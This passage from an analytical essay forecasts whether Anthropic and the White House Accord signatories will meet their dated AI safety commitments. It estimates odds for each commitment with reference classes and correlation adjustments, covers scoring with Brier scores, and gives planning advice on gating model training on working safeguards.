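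The classes give different answers, but they are not equally good. The last one mixes research programmes, conditional safeguards and documents from more than a dozen companies. For a dated goal at Anthropic, the first six rows are more relevant, and they run from 53% to 80%. A sceptic could say the method is worthless because a forecaster can pick a class to get almost any answer. The range is wide, but it still rules out treating the dates as nearly certain or nearly worthless. Some construction planners now use software from a company called nPlan to find similar projects among tens of thousands of past ones, which reduces the need to choose a class by hand, but AI safety has no comparable database.

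Anthropic's goals are also not independent. The same managers allocate staff to all of them, and one emergency could delay several. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of results:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, eight results carry as much information as 3.3 independent ones, so the forecast falls from 70% to 66% and becomes more uncertain. Dependence matters even more for the chance that several goals will all succeed. Anthropic has four goals due between 15 December and 15 January. If each has a 70% chance, the chance of meeting all four is 24% if they are independent and 70% if they all succeed or fail together.

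### Anthropic's next five goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists five dated goals that were still open in late November 2026. The ranges below start from the 53% to 80% in the table of classes, with adjustments where there is evidence about a particular goal. These ranges are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably differ by ten points.

| Goal | Due | Chance of full delivery on time | Counts as kept if |
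|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | 75–90% | Anthropic publishes recommendations to governments on evaluators' funding, access and independence |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | 55–75% | Anthropic reports a system that investigates suspected cyberattacks on some of its products with little or no human involvement |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | 30–50% | Anthropic reports central records of all its critical AI development, and AI analysis of them for insider misconduct and security threats |
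| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | 85–95% | Anthropic publishes a proposal or explains why it won't |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | 45–65% | Anthropic reports finishing at least two-thirds of the improvements on its original list |

Anthropic had apparently not published the proposal on evaluators by 6 December. It still has a good chance of meeting the deadline, because it published its last set of policy proposals three weeks early and already has experience to draw on. But the subject is difficult. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that their funding was unsettled.

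The January policy goal is the one Anthropic is most likely to meet, because it can do so by explaining why it has no proposal. Amodei has also argued publicly for slowing the growth of capabilities, so the company will probably have something to publish.

The two technical goals due on 1 January differ mainly in breadth. Anthropic plans to limit its first automated investigations to possible cyberattacks and to a subset of its products, which makes the first version manageable. The "eyes on everything" goal requires comprehensive records of all critical development activity. Like the Constitution goal, which Anthropic did not fully complete, it has several parts. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers is another reason for doubt, because it suggests that the company may struggle to confirm that its new records are complete.

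The security goal has the most time left but the vaguest criterion for completion. Anthropic aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list that outsiders can't read, and two-thirds is only one reasonable interpretation of that phrase. The staff it moved to this work in May should help, but the two areas it added in October could take resources from the original list. Under the scoring rule, Anthropic can keep its original promise without finishing those additions.

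Outsiders will have to rely on Anthropic's own reports for three of the five goals. Anthropic has sometimes updated its log two to four weeks after events, so it would be fair to wait until 1 March 2027 to score the January goals and until 1 September to score the security goal. A goal would count as met if the work was done on time, even if the log entry was late.

All these estimates may be too low if AI now speeds up safety work as well as capabilities. But the roadmap results already include part of that effect, because they cover February to October 2026, when Anthropic's staff had AI tools. AI is also likely to help some tasks more than others. It could search for jailbreaks around the clock, whereas the work Anthropic postponed or skipped involved physical security and competing demands on staff. A larger upward adjustment would require evidence that a particular goal depends mostly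 on work AI can do.

### The White House deadlines

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December, after officials met the companies.

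*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines for each company. By 31 December, it must form an internal safety team, announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls, and hire an external auditor, though there is no deadline for finishing an audit. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

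The nearest precedent is the Seoul promise, which was also voluntary, made to governments and due by a set date. Of the thirteen companies that still had a framework to write, six published one on time, and three of those six included everything required. Applying the rule of succession to these results gives a 47% chance of meeting the deadline and a 27% chance of meeting it with everything required.

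The Accord's signatories have a better record than the Seoul group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed at Seoul, Meta published a week early, and Nvidia published on time or a few weeks late. SpaceX is the exception because it now owns xAI, whose full framework was 191 days late. The new tasks are also smaller. Hiring an auditor takes less work than writing a policy on catastrophic risk, and a company with safety staff may only need to give those staff a formal role.

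Two companies had probably met the auditor deadline before the White House set it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors on 16 November.

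Whether these arrangements count depends on how "auditor" is defined. Anthropic describes the September pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators", but the December statement quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) refers only to an external auditor who will "monitor model safety". Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points open. A strict definition might include METR but exclude Accenture, because Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity.

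Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, but not Altman's pledge.

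The chance that all six companies meet a deadline has to be lower than the chance for any single company. If Anthropic and OpenAI have already met the auditor deadline and each of the other four has an independent 85% chance, the chance that all six meet it is 0.85⁴, or 52%. Pressure from the White House applies to every company at once, which somewhat raises the chance that they all succeed.

| Promise by all six companies | Due | Chance that all six keep it | Counts as kept if |
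|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | 65–85% | Each company or the White House confirms a team responsible for monitoring model safety |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | 45–65% | Each company has a signed agreement with a named outside organisation to assess its models or safeguards |
| Roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | 40–60% | Each company publishes a plan that includes dates |
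| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | 50–70% | Each company or the White House confirms that written standards are in force |

Under these criteria, evaluators count as auditors, as in Anthropic's wording of the September pledge. Existing teams also count, because the White House did not require new staff. A stricter test of independence would lower the auditor range. Companies don't always announce contracts immediately, so a judge could allow a month after each deadline for evidence to appear, provided the work was finished by the deadline.

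The forecast for standards is fairly high because companies write their own and "minimum" has no public definition, so a confirmed standard could still be weak. The board meeting has no forecast because it is only an aim and boards rarely publicise their meetings.

The overrun ratio will help little with the December deadlines, which came with only 28 days' notice. The better check is whether the auditor later publishes anything, but the companies have set no date for publication.

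### When the forecast affects the result

Publishing a forecast may change what companies do. A company that sees a 40% forecast might add staff to prove it wrong, quietly narrow the goal so it can declare success, or use the low figure as an excuse for missing the deadline.

Extra effort would be a good outcome even though it would make the forecast look bad. Forecasters can better guard against the other two responses by fixing the scope and criteria before the deadline, as in the tables above, and scoring against the first date. They can then grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a kept promise as 1 and a broken one as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the company keeps its promise and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Nine forecasts are too few to show whether a forecaster is skilled,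 but they would add to a very short record.

A pessimistic public forecast could also weaken the pressure a deadline is meant to create. Anthropic wants its dates to make departments cooperate, and a team told that it will probably be late may relax. A company can avoid this by keeping the ambitious date for its staff and using the forecast to decide which other plans should rely on that date.

### What a planner can do

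Forecasters can turn developers' record of past delivery into an allowance like Flyvbjerg's. The table uses the 23 promises from the survival example, with time measured as a multiple of the announced schedule.

| Time allowed | Share still undelivered |
|---|---|
| 1.0 times the schedule | 39% |
| 1.1 times | 35% |
| 1.75 times | 30% |
| 2.1 times | 26% |

A planner who accepts a 30% risk of finishing late would allow 1.75 times the original estimate. If engineers expect a safeguard to take 100 days and the company needs it by 1 July 2027, they should start by 7 January instead of 23 March. The calculation is rough, because an announced schedule may already include some margin and the promises differ greatly in size.

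No multiple in the table brings the risk down to 10%. Doubling the schedule only reduces the undelivered share from 39% to about a quarter, because much of what remains is work that companies put off or apparently dropped. Extra time doesn't help a project without staff, but guaranteed resources might, and so might an early check of whether the people assigned to the work are still on it.

Earlier internal dates are still useful. Buehler and colleagues found that most students with an external deadline met it, even though they missed their own earlier dates. A safety team could likewise aim to finish a safeguard in April if the company needs it in July. The margin disappears if managers treat it as spare time and give the team other work.

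To cover the remaining risk, the company needs a fallback prepared in advance. For example, it could decide now that only vetted customers will get the new model in July if a misuse filter hasn't passed its tests by 1 June. It would also need to build the system for checking customers' identities before the July release.

Planners should also tie each step in capability to working safeguards rather than to the dates when they expect those safeguards to work. Suppose a company plans to train a more dangerous model on 1 March and needs three safeguards by then, each with a 70% chance of being ready. If the three are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one won't be ready. With a fixed training date, the company would have to choose between a delay it hadn't planned and a risk it had promised to avoid. If training starts only once all three pass their tests, a late safeguard delays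 training instead.

The company has to define "working" in advance and test the safeguard wherever the model runs, to avoid a gap like the one in Anthropic's classifiers. An outside evaluator could confirm the result before training begins. That would make it harder for the company to lower the standard when the safeguard is late. The company could still rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, unless changes require approval from someone who doesn't report to the managers responsible for the launch.
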